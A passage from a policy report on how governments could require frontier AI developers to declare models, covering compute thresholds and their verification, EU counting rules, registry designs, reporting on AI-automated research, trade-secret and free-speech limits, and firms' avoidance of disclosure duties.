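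The cluster threshold was also high. Fifty thousand H100 chips have a theoretical maximum of about 5 × 10^19 operations a second, half the proposed threshold. A company that trained on them for 58 days would have had to report the training run, but the cluster's owner would not have had to report the cluster. BIS would therefore have had no cluster report to check against the company's report. The proposal did not specify a precision, however, and the chip's maximum roughly doubles with less precise, 8-bit arithmetic, so the cluster might have been closer to the threshold under another reading.

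Other proposals set much lower thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, three of which would license or monitor clusters above a stated size. Their thresholds are 10^18 operations a second, 10^17 operations a second and 16 H100 chips. All three would cover the cluster in the example.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had finalised the rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as never finalised. The order had lasted less than fifteen months and produced one survey. Revoking it did not change the Defense Production Act, so another president could use the Act to demand similar reports for as long as Congress keeps that power in force.

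### Who could check the figure?

Existing rules that use compute thresholds rely on developers' own reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compared three jurisdictions, including the EU and the United States, and found that none had an independent technical way to verify reported figures or detect unreported training runs.

The easiest check needs no new technology. Erben and colleagues would have each developer report both estimates, one from the model's design and one from its hardware, so that officials could compare them. Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model reports 9.6 × 10^25 operations but also reports using 50,000 chips for 90 days at the speed given above. The hardware estimate would be about 1.6 × 10^26, some 60% higher. The gap may have an innocent explanation, such as a failed run that had to restart, or the developer may have left out a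 long period of reinforcement learning. In either case, officials would know to ask about the gap. A developer that invented both figures could make them agree, so the method mainly catches mistakes and careless lies.

Erben and colleagues also suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This check is much rougher. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, used benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of models whose true figure it knew, and its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, the estimate was 4.6 times too high. A regulator using this method might have suspected DeepSeek of hiding most of its training compute when it had trained the model efficiently.

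Cloud companies could provide a more independent check. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues proposed that these companies keep records of large customers, verify what those customers are doing and help enforce the rules. A cloud company already knows from its billing how many chips a customer rents and for how long, and can use this to spot a likely training run without reading the customer's data. Erben and colleagues compare the idea to the identity checks banks use to prevent money laundering.

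The US government nearly adopted part of this. The 2023 order also told Commerce to propose that US cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. Commerce published a proposal in January 2024 but had not finalized it when Trump revoked the order. In the EU, Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the AI Act authorizes officials to obtain such data from cloud companies, which may also resist for fear of exposing customers' secrets.

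The threshold for cloud reports would need to be lower than the one for developers. If a developer rented 10,000 chips from each of five companies for 58 days, each company would supply 2 × 10^25 operations. A duty to report customers above 10^26 would cover none of these rentals. A threshold of 10^25 would cover all five, and an official could add them up if the reports named the same customer. Cloud reports would be less useful for developers that own their data centres, such as Google and Meta, because they would be reporting on themselves.

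Checks on the chips themselves would cover those companies too. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a scheme with three parts. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a record of the model weights in the chip's memory for an inspector to retrieve later. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to prove how it had produced those weights. Governments would track sales of advanced chips so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

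Inspectors would not need to examine every chip. If a developer used 1,000 of its 50,000 chips for an undeclared run and each chip kept a record, an inspector who picked 150 chips at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that was used. The difficult parts are making records that the owner cannot alter and getting access to the chips, some of which would be abroad. None of the AI laws in force described so far requires such records.

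Officials can find the largest data centres without these reports. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that such sites use too much power and land to hide from grid records and satellite images. But newer training methods let a developer spread a run across many smaller sites, which are harder to spot. If the connections between them were slower than 300 gigabits a second, the proposed US rule would have treated each site as a separate cluster, and each might have been too small to report. The paper recommends requiring owners to register clusters above a set limit on computing speed, memory or both, in addition to any rules for models. Memory is a useful second test because, in a common form of distributed training, each site has to hold a full copy of the model.

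### What counts as training?

Even an accurate figure depends on what the developer has to count, and the EU sets this out in more detail than New York does. The Commission generally wants developers to count all computing power that contributes to a model's capabilities, but its guidelines list several exceptions.

| Computing power spent on | Must the developer count it? | Commission's reason |
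|---|---|---|
| Adjusting the model's own parameters, including in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | It contributes directly to capabilities |
| Generating artificial training data that the public cannot access | Yes, including data later discarded | The developer needed the full set to select the best examples |
| Training other models whose weights go into this one | Yes | The new model builds on that training |
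| Generating artificial data that is publicly available | No | It may be impossible to tell from other public data |
| Training a larger model that this one learns to imitate | No | None given |
| Training separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning | No | None given |
| Safety tests | No | They do not improve the model |
| Failed or exploratory experiments | No | They help only through what people learn from them |

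The exception for imitation could matter most. Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. The small model can perform far better than you would expect from its own training compute.

Suppose the developer uses the 400-billion-parameter model to write 2 trillion tokens of private training text. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter, so this uses 1.6 × 10^24 operations, which the developer has to count. The developer then trains a 30-billion-parameter model on that text and 8 trillion other tokens, using another 1.8 × 10^24 operations. The reported total is 3.4 × 10^24, about a third of the EU threshold, although the small model has learned from one that took 9.6 × 10^25 operations to train. The small model's compute would not require the developer to notify the Commission, though the Commission could still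 designate the model.

A developer could also exploit the exception for public data by using a great deal of computing power to generate training text, publishing the text, and then leaving that computing power out of its total. Competitors could use the text too, which would discourage most companies from trying this. The Commission might also object that the developer had ignored the general rule.

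Notification rules based on computing power can also miss a company that improves someone else's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, that company becomes responsible for the model as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model, a third is 3.2 × 10^25 operations. Another company could therefore use 3 × 10^25 operations to make it more capable and normally not have to give notice, even though that is three times the EU threshold for a new model. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission says it will still assess each case.

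California's vetoed SB 1047 dealt with this more directly. Under the final text, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing more than $10 million, would have created another covered model. That threshold would have been the same for original models of any size, whereas the EU's is higher for larger ones.

*Beyond Training* (2026) describes four ways, taken from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos, to get frontier capabilities while staying below a threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand a trained model by adding parameters, or let the finished model use more computing power on each answer. The EU's rule on reused weights should cover much of the second and third methods, provided the developer knows how much computing power went into the original models.

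The fourth, which OpenAI used for o1, does not add to training compute. A model that writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, instead of 1,000, uses about a hundred times as much computing power on that answer. Counting this would be hard, because the amount varies from one question to the next and a customer may choose it. *Beyond Training* concludes that training thresholds are useful for identifying models that may be highly capable, but cannot govern how people use those models afterwards.

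Developers will go further to stay under a threshold if crossing it brings heavier duties. Few would redesign a model to avoid filing New York's four-item statement, but the safety duties that come with the same thresholds may be much more burdensome. The leading companies train well above these levels and would fall behind if they held back. A smaller company whose next model would only just cross the line therefore seems to have the most reason to game the threshold.

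### How many models are above the thresholds?

Epoch AI's most detailed list, from mid-2025, contains 33 publicly disclosed models with estimated training compute of at least 10^25 operations. Epoch could not rule out that another 22 also reached that level. Only two models had estimates above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, and Epoch called the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative.

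Most of the other estimates were uncertain too. Epoch rated 9 of the 33 as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and 10 as speculative, because many developers do not publish enough to calculate the figure. Even full-time industry specialists were often guessing, so requiring developers to report this one number would add to public knowledge if the authority published it. Officials would also learn of models that developers had not publicly disclosed, which no outside list can include.

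The totals should be much higher by now. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 depending on investment and the number of competing companies. It projected more than 200 by 2030. These counts treat a model and its fine-tuned versions as one, so a law that required a notice for each version would produce more filings. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecast 103 to 306 models above the lower EU threshold by the end of 2028.

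An authority that only registered models could easily handle a few hundred notices, but one that wanted to evaluate every model thoroughly would struggle with 300. New York will have fewer filings than the EU because it registers companies, and one company may train many large models.

### The case for and against a compute threshold

Heim and Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute is the best measure available as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, partly because outsiders can potentially verify it. They do not think it should determine by itself which safety measures a developer must take. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, reached a similar view and advised against using compute alone. It noted that compute does not measure how widely people will use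 a model, which also affects the risk.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker is more critical. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. Smaller models often outperform larger ones from a year or two earlier because developers have found better data and training methods. A fixed threshold may therefore cover an old model that is no longer a concern and miss a new one that is. If governments use thresholds at all, Hooker would prefer that they be updated as the field changes and take account of other measures of risk.

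*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains why a compute threshold can drift from its purpose. Compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and developers may change their behaviour once the law sets a compute threshold. Drafts of SB 1047 included two ways to keep the threshold current, with opposite effects. In May 2024 the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also any model trained with enough compute that it could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. That second test would have covered more models as training became more efficient. The final version replaced it with a requirement that models above the 10^26 threshold also cost more than $100 million to train, which would have excluded more models as computing became cheaper.

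Hooker's objection is strong against a rule that treats every model below the threshold as safe, but weaker against one that uses the threshold to decide which developers to question, provided the authority has another way to reach models that the threshold misses. The EU can designate such models. New York cannot, but its register covers companies, so a developer that has trained one very large model and has enough revenue stays on the register when it distils a smaller one, and the state will at least know whom to ask about the smaller model. Neither approach would automatically identify a company that built a dangerous model by imitating someone else's and had never crossed a threshold.

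There is also disagreement about where to set the threshold. Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less computing power, which is a reason to lower the threshold over time, but the growing number of large models is a reason to raise it. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year, so that officials can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They think the present threshold covers older models that probably do not pose systemic risks.

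That argument depends on how many models officials can evaluate, so it is much weaker when applied to a notice. Hadfield would set a registration threshold at the point where the state no longer knows what developers are building, which could mean keeping it low. The EU could address both concerns by requiring notice at 10^25 and starting the heavier duties at 10^26, but at present a single threshold triggers the notice and the heavier duties.

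The AI Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when technology makes that necessary. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the 10^25 threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had asked the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. The threshold was still 10^25 after the July amendments to the Act.

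## How detailed must a declaration be?

A compute threshold settles which developers have to file, but what the authority learns from them depends on what the form requires. An official who oversees AI developers might want answers to six questions:

- Who is the developer? A name, owners and a contact let the official serve legal papers or telephone someone in an emergency.
- Which models exist? With a list of names, versions and dates, the official can connect an incident to a company and learn of models that nobody has released.
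- How did the developer train them? Figures for size, data and training compute show which models a rule covers and how fast the largest are growing.
- What can they do? Test results help the official decide which models to examine first.
- How does the firm use them internally? The answer can reveal a risk months before release, or in a model that the firm never releases.
- What safeguards do they have? The official can compare the precautions with the dangers.

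A developer already has records of its ownership, model names and training compute, and these facts change slowly. Capabilities, internal use and safeguards are harder to declare, because the answers depend on how the developer tests its models and can change within weeks.

### A register of models, field by field

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) contains the most detailed design for such a register. Hadfield co-wrote the paper and worked on it with Cuéllar and O'Reilly, so it is in effect the full specification of the registry the three had proposed a year earlier. The form is meant to be one that developers can complete mostly from existing records, with a clear purpose for every field and no standard for a model to meet.

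A model would qualify if its training used at least 10^26 operations or 10^14 tokens, or if it had at least 10^12 parameters active when it runs. The compute threshold would fall to 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on data from a dangerous field, such as biological sequences or cyberattacks, and for models shown to make harm in such a field easier. Developers would then report the following.

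| Field | What the developer reports | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Legal and trade names, registration number, legal structure, address, emergency contact | Officials can find whoever is responsible |
| Model | Family name, a unique name for each version, release date, whether it is still on the market | Officials can tell versions apart |
| Openness | Licence, and whether users can obtain the weights, training data or source code | Nobody can withdraw an open model after release, so it may need different rules |
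| Size | Total parameters, to within 10%, and the average number active in use | Size is a rough guide to capability |
| Training compute | Operations used in training and later fine-tuning, to within 10% | Compute is also a guide to capability, and developers can measure it easily |
| Training data | Number of tokens, to within 5%, and types of data chosen from a list | The types can reveal training in a dangerous field |
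| Architecture | General design, types of layer and major innovations, but too little to copy | A better design can do more with the same compute |
| Hardware | Total speed of the computing clusters, and the name of any cloud provider | Officials learn the scale without learning where the chips are |
| Security | How the developer protects the weights, data and source code | Thieves could misuse a stolen model |
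| Evaluations | Methods and results of any tests the developer has run | Officials see how developers measure risk |
| Functions | Main purpose and other important uses, in plain language | Later rules could concentrate on risky uses |
| Monitoring | What the developer tracks after release, and what triggers a response | Real use reveals behaviour that tests miss |

McKernon and colleagues left out the sources of training data because developers guard them closely and fear lawsuits over them. They also chose not to require any particular test because the available ones were immature. A developer that had run no tests would have no results to report.

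Developers release many versions of a model, and by 2024 the GPT-3 family had at least fifty members. McKernon and colleagues would let a developer group similar versions and complete the whole form only for the most capable. A later version would need a full entry if it exceeded the previous best by about 20% in size, training compute, data or a dangerous capability. If the largest version had 500 billion parameters, one with 550 billion might need only a name on the register, while one with 610 billion would need a full entry. But if a version improved by using more computing power on each answer, its size, training compute and data would not increase, so only capability tests could show that it needed a full entry. McKernon and colleagues acknowledged that reliable tests did not yet exist.

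McKernon and colleagues proposed that developers register a model before releasing it to the public. They accepted that a model can do harm before then, for instance if someone steals it, but thought earlier registration would produce less reliable entries and burden developers with filings about experiments they never released. That judgement looks weaker now that developers rely on unreleased models for much of their own research.

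### Sorting information by who receives it

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), to which Hadfield also contributed, proposes a second design that divides information according to who should see it. Only government would learn how a developer builds and deploys its models, including training runs under way or planned. Government, other developers and independent experts would all receive test results, reports of incidents and near misses, evidence of dangerous capabilities, and descriptions of safeguards. A report of a hazardous use, for example, would describe what happened but leave out the model's design and data.

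A developer would see its rivals' safety reports only if it filed its own. Copies for rivals and outside experts could omit the filing developer's name to protect its reputation, though government would normally know it. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that readers might guess the name from the tests described, and they often would guess correctly, because there are so few frontier developers. Government could also divide the information among its agencies, for example by sending findings about pathogens to a biosecurity agency.

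Some information does not fit neatly into either group. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is a safeguard, but it also improves the product, so a developer may not want competitors to have it. Kolt and colleagues give examples for cybersecurity and biology but do not draw a precise line.

The two designs differ on data centres. Kolt and colleagues list their physical locations among the items a developer could give to government, while McKernon and colleagues would leave them out because a leak could help a saboteur. Leaving them out of a routine form seems better, because officials can find the largest sites in other ways and ask about the rest when they need to.

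### One company on four forms

Orrin, an invented company, is privately held, has an office in New York and earned $3 billion last year. It sells a model, Orrin 1, in the United States and Europe. Orrin 1 has 500 billion parameters, all active, and was trained on 40 trillion tokens, so its training took about 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

Orrin trained a second model, Orrin 2, on 200,000 H100 chips for 58 days, using about 4 × 10^26 operations. The company has no plans to sell it. Its engineers use Orrin 2 to write code and run experiments, and in the company's own tests the model broke into well-defended computers.

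| Form | Orrin 1, on sale | Orrin 2, internal only | Questions left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York disclosure statement | Nothing | Nothing | Everything except who owns the company, where it is and whom to contact |
| EU notice | An estimate of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, above the 10^25 threshold | Probably nothing, because Orrin does not plan to put it on the European market | What either model can do, how Orrin uses Orrin 2, and what safeguards either has |
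| Proposed US compute report | The training run, protection of the weights, and results of attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour | The same, plus the cluster, whose maximum speed of 2 × 10^20 operations a second exceeds the threshold | How Orrin uses Orrin 2, unless officials think to ask |
| 2024 registry design | All twelve fields | Nothing before public release | Whether Orrin 2 exists, and where Orrin 1's training data came from |

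The 2024 registry would have the longest entry of the four, but the entry would cover only the weaker model. The proposed US report would reveal Orrin 2 because it applied to training, even if no release followed. But if officials sent their questions during the 58 days of training, Orrin would have no break-in to report yet, and officials would have to ask again later.

New York would learn a little more from Orrin's transparency report on Orrin 1 and its confidential risk summaries on Orrin 2. The summaries could mention the break-ins, but Orrin wouldn't have to report in them how much of its research the model now does, and none of the four forms has a field for that either.

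### Reporting AI's part in AI research

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants developers to report exactly this. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) covered the group's proposal in October. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (ARI, 2026), a blueprint published in August, describes how such filings could work. The blueprint would cover companies that have trained or started to train a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Unlike New York's revenue test, the spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing.

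The filings follow the pattern of US securities law, which requires listed companies to report every quarter and to report major events within days. A developer would file figures every quarter on how far AI has taken over its research, and would file again within four business days of discovering a material change. ARI would rely on figures that an auditor could check, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work and the share of AI outputs that a person examined. Estimates of how many hours of human research the AI had replaced would only supplement these figures, because each developer would calculate the estimates in its own way.

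Suppose Orrin 2 used 20% of the company's research computing in one quarter and 55% in the next, while the share of its work that people checked fell from 50% to 10%. Officials would see that the model was using much more computing power under less supervision. They could not tell from those figures whether research had sped up, since the model might be wasting the extra computing power, or whether the remaining checks were any good. ARI would therefore also have developers report whether supervisors can step in before the company uses an AI's output, and whether those supervisors have enough time and information to verify it.

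ARI argues that faster research could increase every other danger and outpace the government's updates to its safety standards. It adds that companies hold the evidence about automated research and have reasons to keep it private. Some companies publish figures, however. According to International Business Times' *Claude Is Helping Build Its Own Successor* (2026), Anthropic reported that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on its most-used internal platform, and that AI led 26% of its research and development. International Business Times' *AI Is Doing More Of The Work Behind New AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic also released data on the oversight of agents and on safety spending. A developer can evidently produce such numbers without great difficulty, but officials cannot compare them across companies as long as each company decides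 what counts as AI "leading" a project.

The filings are a form of notification, but the blueprint also includes binding safety standards, government examinations and emergency powers to halt a model. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Washington think tank IFP, likewise recommends that Congress require companies to be transparent about how they manage the risks of automated research.

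### The costs of asking for more

The most obvious burden is staff time. a16z's *AI Model Facts*, published by a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, argues that a large company can spread the work across its lawyers and policy staff, while a startup may not even have a general counsel. This is a reasonable objection to H.R. 8094, the proposed AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which would cover general-purpose models with as few as 1 billion parameters, according to LegisLetter's *H.R. 8094*. Orrin 1 has 500 times as many. The objection has little force against a register of frontier developers. BIS estimated that even its own, much more detailed questions would have cost each company very little compared with a training run.

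Government needs staff too, and has more trouble hiring them. IFP recommends at least $84 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, although reading reports would be only part of its work. A register with twelve fields might be worse than one with four if nobody can judge the entries, because the public would assume that someone was checking them.

Some fields also go out of date much faster than others. Orrin 1's safeguards might change next week, while its original training compute is fixed. McKernon and colleagues propose that developers confirm or correct their entries twice a year. They thought quarterly updates would put constant pressure on developers and reveal little more, while annual ones would let the register go out of date. ARI's quarterly schedule better suits the faster pace of 2026, at least for reports on internal use. A single schedule for the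 whole form makes little sense. A developer could report ownership and training compute once, correct them when they change, and report capabilities and internal use every quarter.

A detailed register would also attract thieves. In 2015 the US government discovered that hackers had stolen personnel records from its Office of Personnel Management. The breach affected 22.1 million records, and McKernon and colleagues cite it as a reason for caution. A spy with access to an AI register could learn which company had the model best at breaking into computers and how that company protected it. An authority can reduce this danger by collecting less. Under ARI's blueprint, developers would keep the underlying records, and the government or an approved examiner could inspect them if a filing raised concerns.

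Standard forms also encourage generic answers. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) argues that common disclosure standards helped build strong securities markets and could build trust in AI. But many listed companies padded their annual reports with risks that apply to any business. In 2020 the US Securities and Exchange Commission responded by telling companies to put generic risks at the end of the risk section, and to add a summary if the section ran past fifteen pages.

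AI developers would have similar reasons to be vague. McKernon and colleagues expect vagueness particularly in descriptions of a model's architecture, which officials would struggle to check. As with outcomes in a trial registry, a form can limit this by requiring numbers, dates and named tests wherever possible. Instead of writing "we test extensively for cyber risks", Orrin would have to give the name of the test, the date, the model version and the score.

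A short statement can also be valuable if someone could later prove it false. Anthropic's proposal for minimum transparency rules would require a company to confirm, before releasing a frontier model, that it had put its published safety framework into practice. This confirmation adds one line to a form, but an executive would have to be sure of the facts before signing it.

### Who may read the entries?

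A fully public AI register would let outsiders check the entries, as they do with clinical trials, but it would also reveal test results that could help an attacker and technical details that could help a competitor. If the register were confidential, only officials could spot a false entry, and the public could not tell whether officials were checking the entries.

Most recent designs use tiered access, in which different readers see different parts of a declaration. McKernon and colleagues would keep nearly everything confidential but let anyone look up whether a developer had registered a model. ARI proposes publishing summaries of the filings about safety, testing and oversight, along with an annual report that combines all companies' figures. H.R. 8094 would instead have companies publish their disclosures and send only personal and cybersecurity-sensitive material privately to the Federal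 Trade Commission. Developers who built on someone else's model would have to link to the original model's disclosures, according to the law firm blog Alston Privacy, so a reader could trace a product back to its source.

New York's act leaves many of these decisions to the developer, which may redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the full version for five years. Readers can therefore tell that something is missing, but officials start with the same redacted text because the developer does not have to send the full version to the state. The chemical industry has habitually claimed secrecy that it would not defend, which suggests that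 someone should check AI developers' redactions. Requiring developers to file the unredacted version with DIGIT would let officials do so at little extra cost.

Redaction can remove most of the strongest evidence from a disclosure, as happened in a recent voluntary assessment. In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The public therefore has an independent estimate, which is far better than nothing, but must largely trust METR's account of how it was reached. A government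 register with tiered access would leave the public in much the same position, but officials could see the evidence too.

### Trade secrets and compelled speech

The US Constitution limits what an authority can do with a company's secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that data a company gives to a regulator can be the company's property, so the government may owe compensation if it publishes the data or uses them to help a rival. Monsanto had submitted research to EPA to get its pesticides approved, and the outcome depended on whether the law protected the data when Monsanto filed them. From 1972 to 1978, the pesticide statute protected data that a company had marked as trade secrets, so disclosing those data could be a taking of property. After 1978, the statute explicitly allowed EPA to disclose health and safety data. The Court found no taking for data filed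 under the new rules, because Monsanto had accepted those terms in return for permission to sell.

A legislature that wants to publish part of an AI register should therefore say so in the statute before the first developer files. Promising confidentiality and later withdrawing the promise would be expensive. The government's position would also be weaker than in Monsanto's case, because a developer that only gives notice receives no approval in exchange for its secrets. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies report the ingredients of each brand and let the state publish them. The court was not persuaded that permission to keep selling cigarettes was a fair exchange. The harm to the companies would have come from publication, so a confidential register is much safer from this kind of challenge.

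Confidentiality helps less against the argument that requiring a declaration compels speech, which the First Amendment restricts. A California law required large social media companies to report to the state how they defined and dealt with hate speech, extremism and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found this part of the law probably unconstitutional because it made companies take positions on controversial subjects. California agreed in 2025 not to enforce it. A few weeks before the X decision, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court had blocked a requirement that online businesses assess for the state how their services might expose children to harmful content, even though the law would have kept those assessments confidential.

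US courts are more willing to uphold a duty to disclose plain facts about a company's own product, so a count of operations or a test score should qualify more easily than an opinion about how dangerous a model is. New York's confidential risk summaries are more open to legal challenge than its four-item statement, though far more useful. The state could reply that the Ninth Circuit cases concerned opinions about lawful speech, whereas its summaries concern physical harm and large financial losses. Ninth Circuit decisions also do not bind courts in New York.

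xAI made both constitutional arguments in December 2025, when it sued to block a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. It claimed that the law took its trade secrets and compelled it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had argued mostly in generalities and had not shown which of its own secrets the summary would reveal. The ruling did not settle whether the law is constitutional.

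## How do firms avoid declaring, and what makes them file?

A declaration duty that survives a court challenge still depends on firms to comply. A firm can avoid it by not filing, by arranging its business so that the rule does not apply, or by filing something late, empty or false. The first deadline for New York's register has not yet arrived, so most of the evidence about AI comes from older disclosure duties, especially a New York City law on hiring software.

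### When a missing notice proves nothing

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, applies to employers that use automated tools to screen job candidates or choose employees for promotion in the city. An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool each year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, post a summary of the results online, and tell candidates about the tool. The law resembles a notification regime, except that employers publish these documents themselves and there is no central register. Employers do not need permission to use a tool and do not have to stop using one because the audit went badly.

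In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). By September 2024, a crowd-sourced tracker listed only 25 companies with posted audits, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

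Wright and colleagues could not tell whether the 95% of employers with no audit online were breaking the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. Each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies. An employer with no audit online might therefore be breaking the law, using an exempt tool, or using no tool at all. Wright and colleagues call this condition "null compliance".

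Suppose two employers buy the same software and give its score 40% of the weight in hiring decisions. The first gives an interview and references 30% each. The software counts for more than any other factor, so the law applies. The second gives the interview 45% and references 15%, so it is exempt. A third employer uses the same weights as the first but ignores the law, and a job applicant can't tell it apart from the second.

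*Auditing Work* (2024), based on 16 interviews with experts and practitioners, concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. It attributed this partly to industry lobbying, which narrowed the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered themselves exempt.

Employers also had a reason to decide, when in doubt, that the law did not cover them. The fine is $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, while a published audit that showed bias could help a rejected applicant sue. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, which describes the same research project, explains why a company's lawyers might consider non-compliance the smaller risk. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool passes 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb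 minimum in discrimination cases. Nearly all the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8, either because the tools were fair or because employers with worse results decided that the law did not cover them.

The city's enforcement did little to settle such doubts. It relied on complaints, but applicants can hardly complain about a tool they have never heard of. When state auditors called the city's hotline to report problems with hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the responsible department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had particular trouble spotting violations when an employer disclosed nothing, according to a state comptroller's newsletter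 reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

The city has agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools. Those changes should help it investigate employers it already suspects, but to deal with null compliance, the city would have to make employers declare their exemptions. Anyone using screening software would file a one-line statement of whether the law covers that software, and why. Officials could then treat a missing statement as a violation and a false one as a misstatement.

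The EU's AI Act requires a provider to give notice when its model crosses the compute threshold, even if the provider thinks the model deserves an exemption. New York has no equivalent rule, so a missing filing could mean either that a company believes it falls below the compute or revenue threshold or that it is breaking the law. The legislature could require a short statement from every company that has trained a model with more than, for example, 10^25 operations. DIGIT probably could not impose this requirement under section 1428, which applies only to large frontier developers.

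Null compliance is a smaller danger for frontier AI than for hiring software, because an official could list most of the likely developers from memory. It is greatest among new companies and companies that use their models only internally.

### Staying outside the definition

Besides holding down its reported training compute, a company can avoid New York's register through its revenue, its corporate structure or its location.

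A firm could not avoid registering by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary, because the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds a developer's revenue to that of its affiliates, including any company that controls it, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. But the act does not define control. Suppose a software group with $50 billion in revenue sets up a laboratory with other investors, keeps 40% of the shares and appoints a minority of the board. The laboratory trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, gives the group an exclusive licence and earns $200 million a year from it. If the group does not control the laboratory, only the laboratory's own revenue counts, and it does not have to register.

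The group might not have to register either, because it has licensed a frontier model but hasn't trained one. If it fine-tuned the model, the state could argue that it had become a developer, because the act counts the original training together with later fine-tuning. It is unclear whether this applies when one company trained the model and another fine-tuned it.

Companies already make such investments for ordinary commercial reasons, so a model could escape registration without anyone intending it. The best-known laboratories earn far more than $500 million by themselves, which limits the problem to newer ones. A spending test, like the one ARI proposes, would cover the laboratory in the example because training the model would require heavy spending. The legislature could also count the revenue of any investor with, for instance, a 25% stake.

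The act's location requirement may be a bigger gap. The act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". A company that sells a model to the public can hardly avoid that without giving up its New York customers, which would cost it much more than registering. An internal model is much easier to keep out of the state. Orrin, the invented company, has a New York office and a model it does not sell, Orrin 2. If it let only its California engineers use Orrin 2, it could argue that the act did not cover that model and leave it out of the confidential risk summaries. Orrin would still be on the register because of Orrin 1, and its four-item statement would not change.

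The EU's rules also depend on where a model is offered, because they apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. They are similarly weak on models that a company never offers to anyone. A legislature could close this gap by requiring any developer that does business in the state to report on all its frontier models. If New York did this, it might face a constitutional challenge for regulating conduct in other states, although a duty to report on that conduct would be easier to defend than a restriction on it.

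### Late and incomplete filings

Governments have been slow to declare their own use of AI. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, introduced in 2021, asks public bodies to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions about them. A record covers who is responsible for the tool, how it works, what data it uses, how staff supervise it and what could go wrong. In February 2024 the government announced that central departments would have to publish these records, but this was a policy requirement, with no statute or fine to enforce it.

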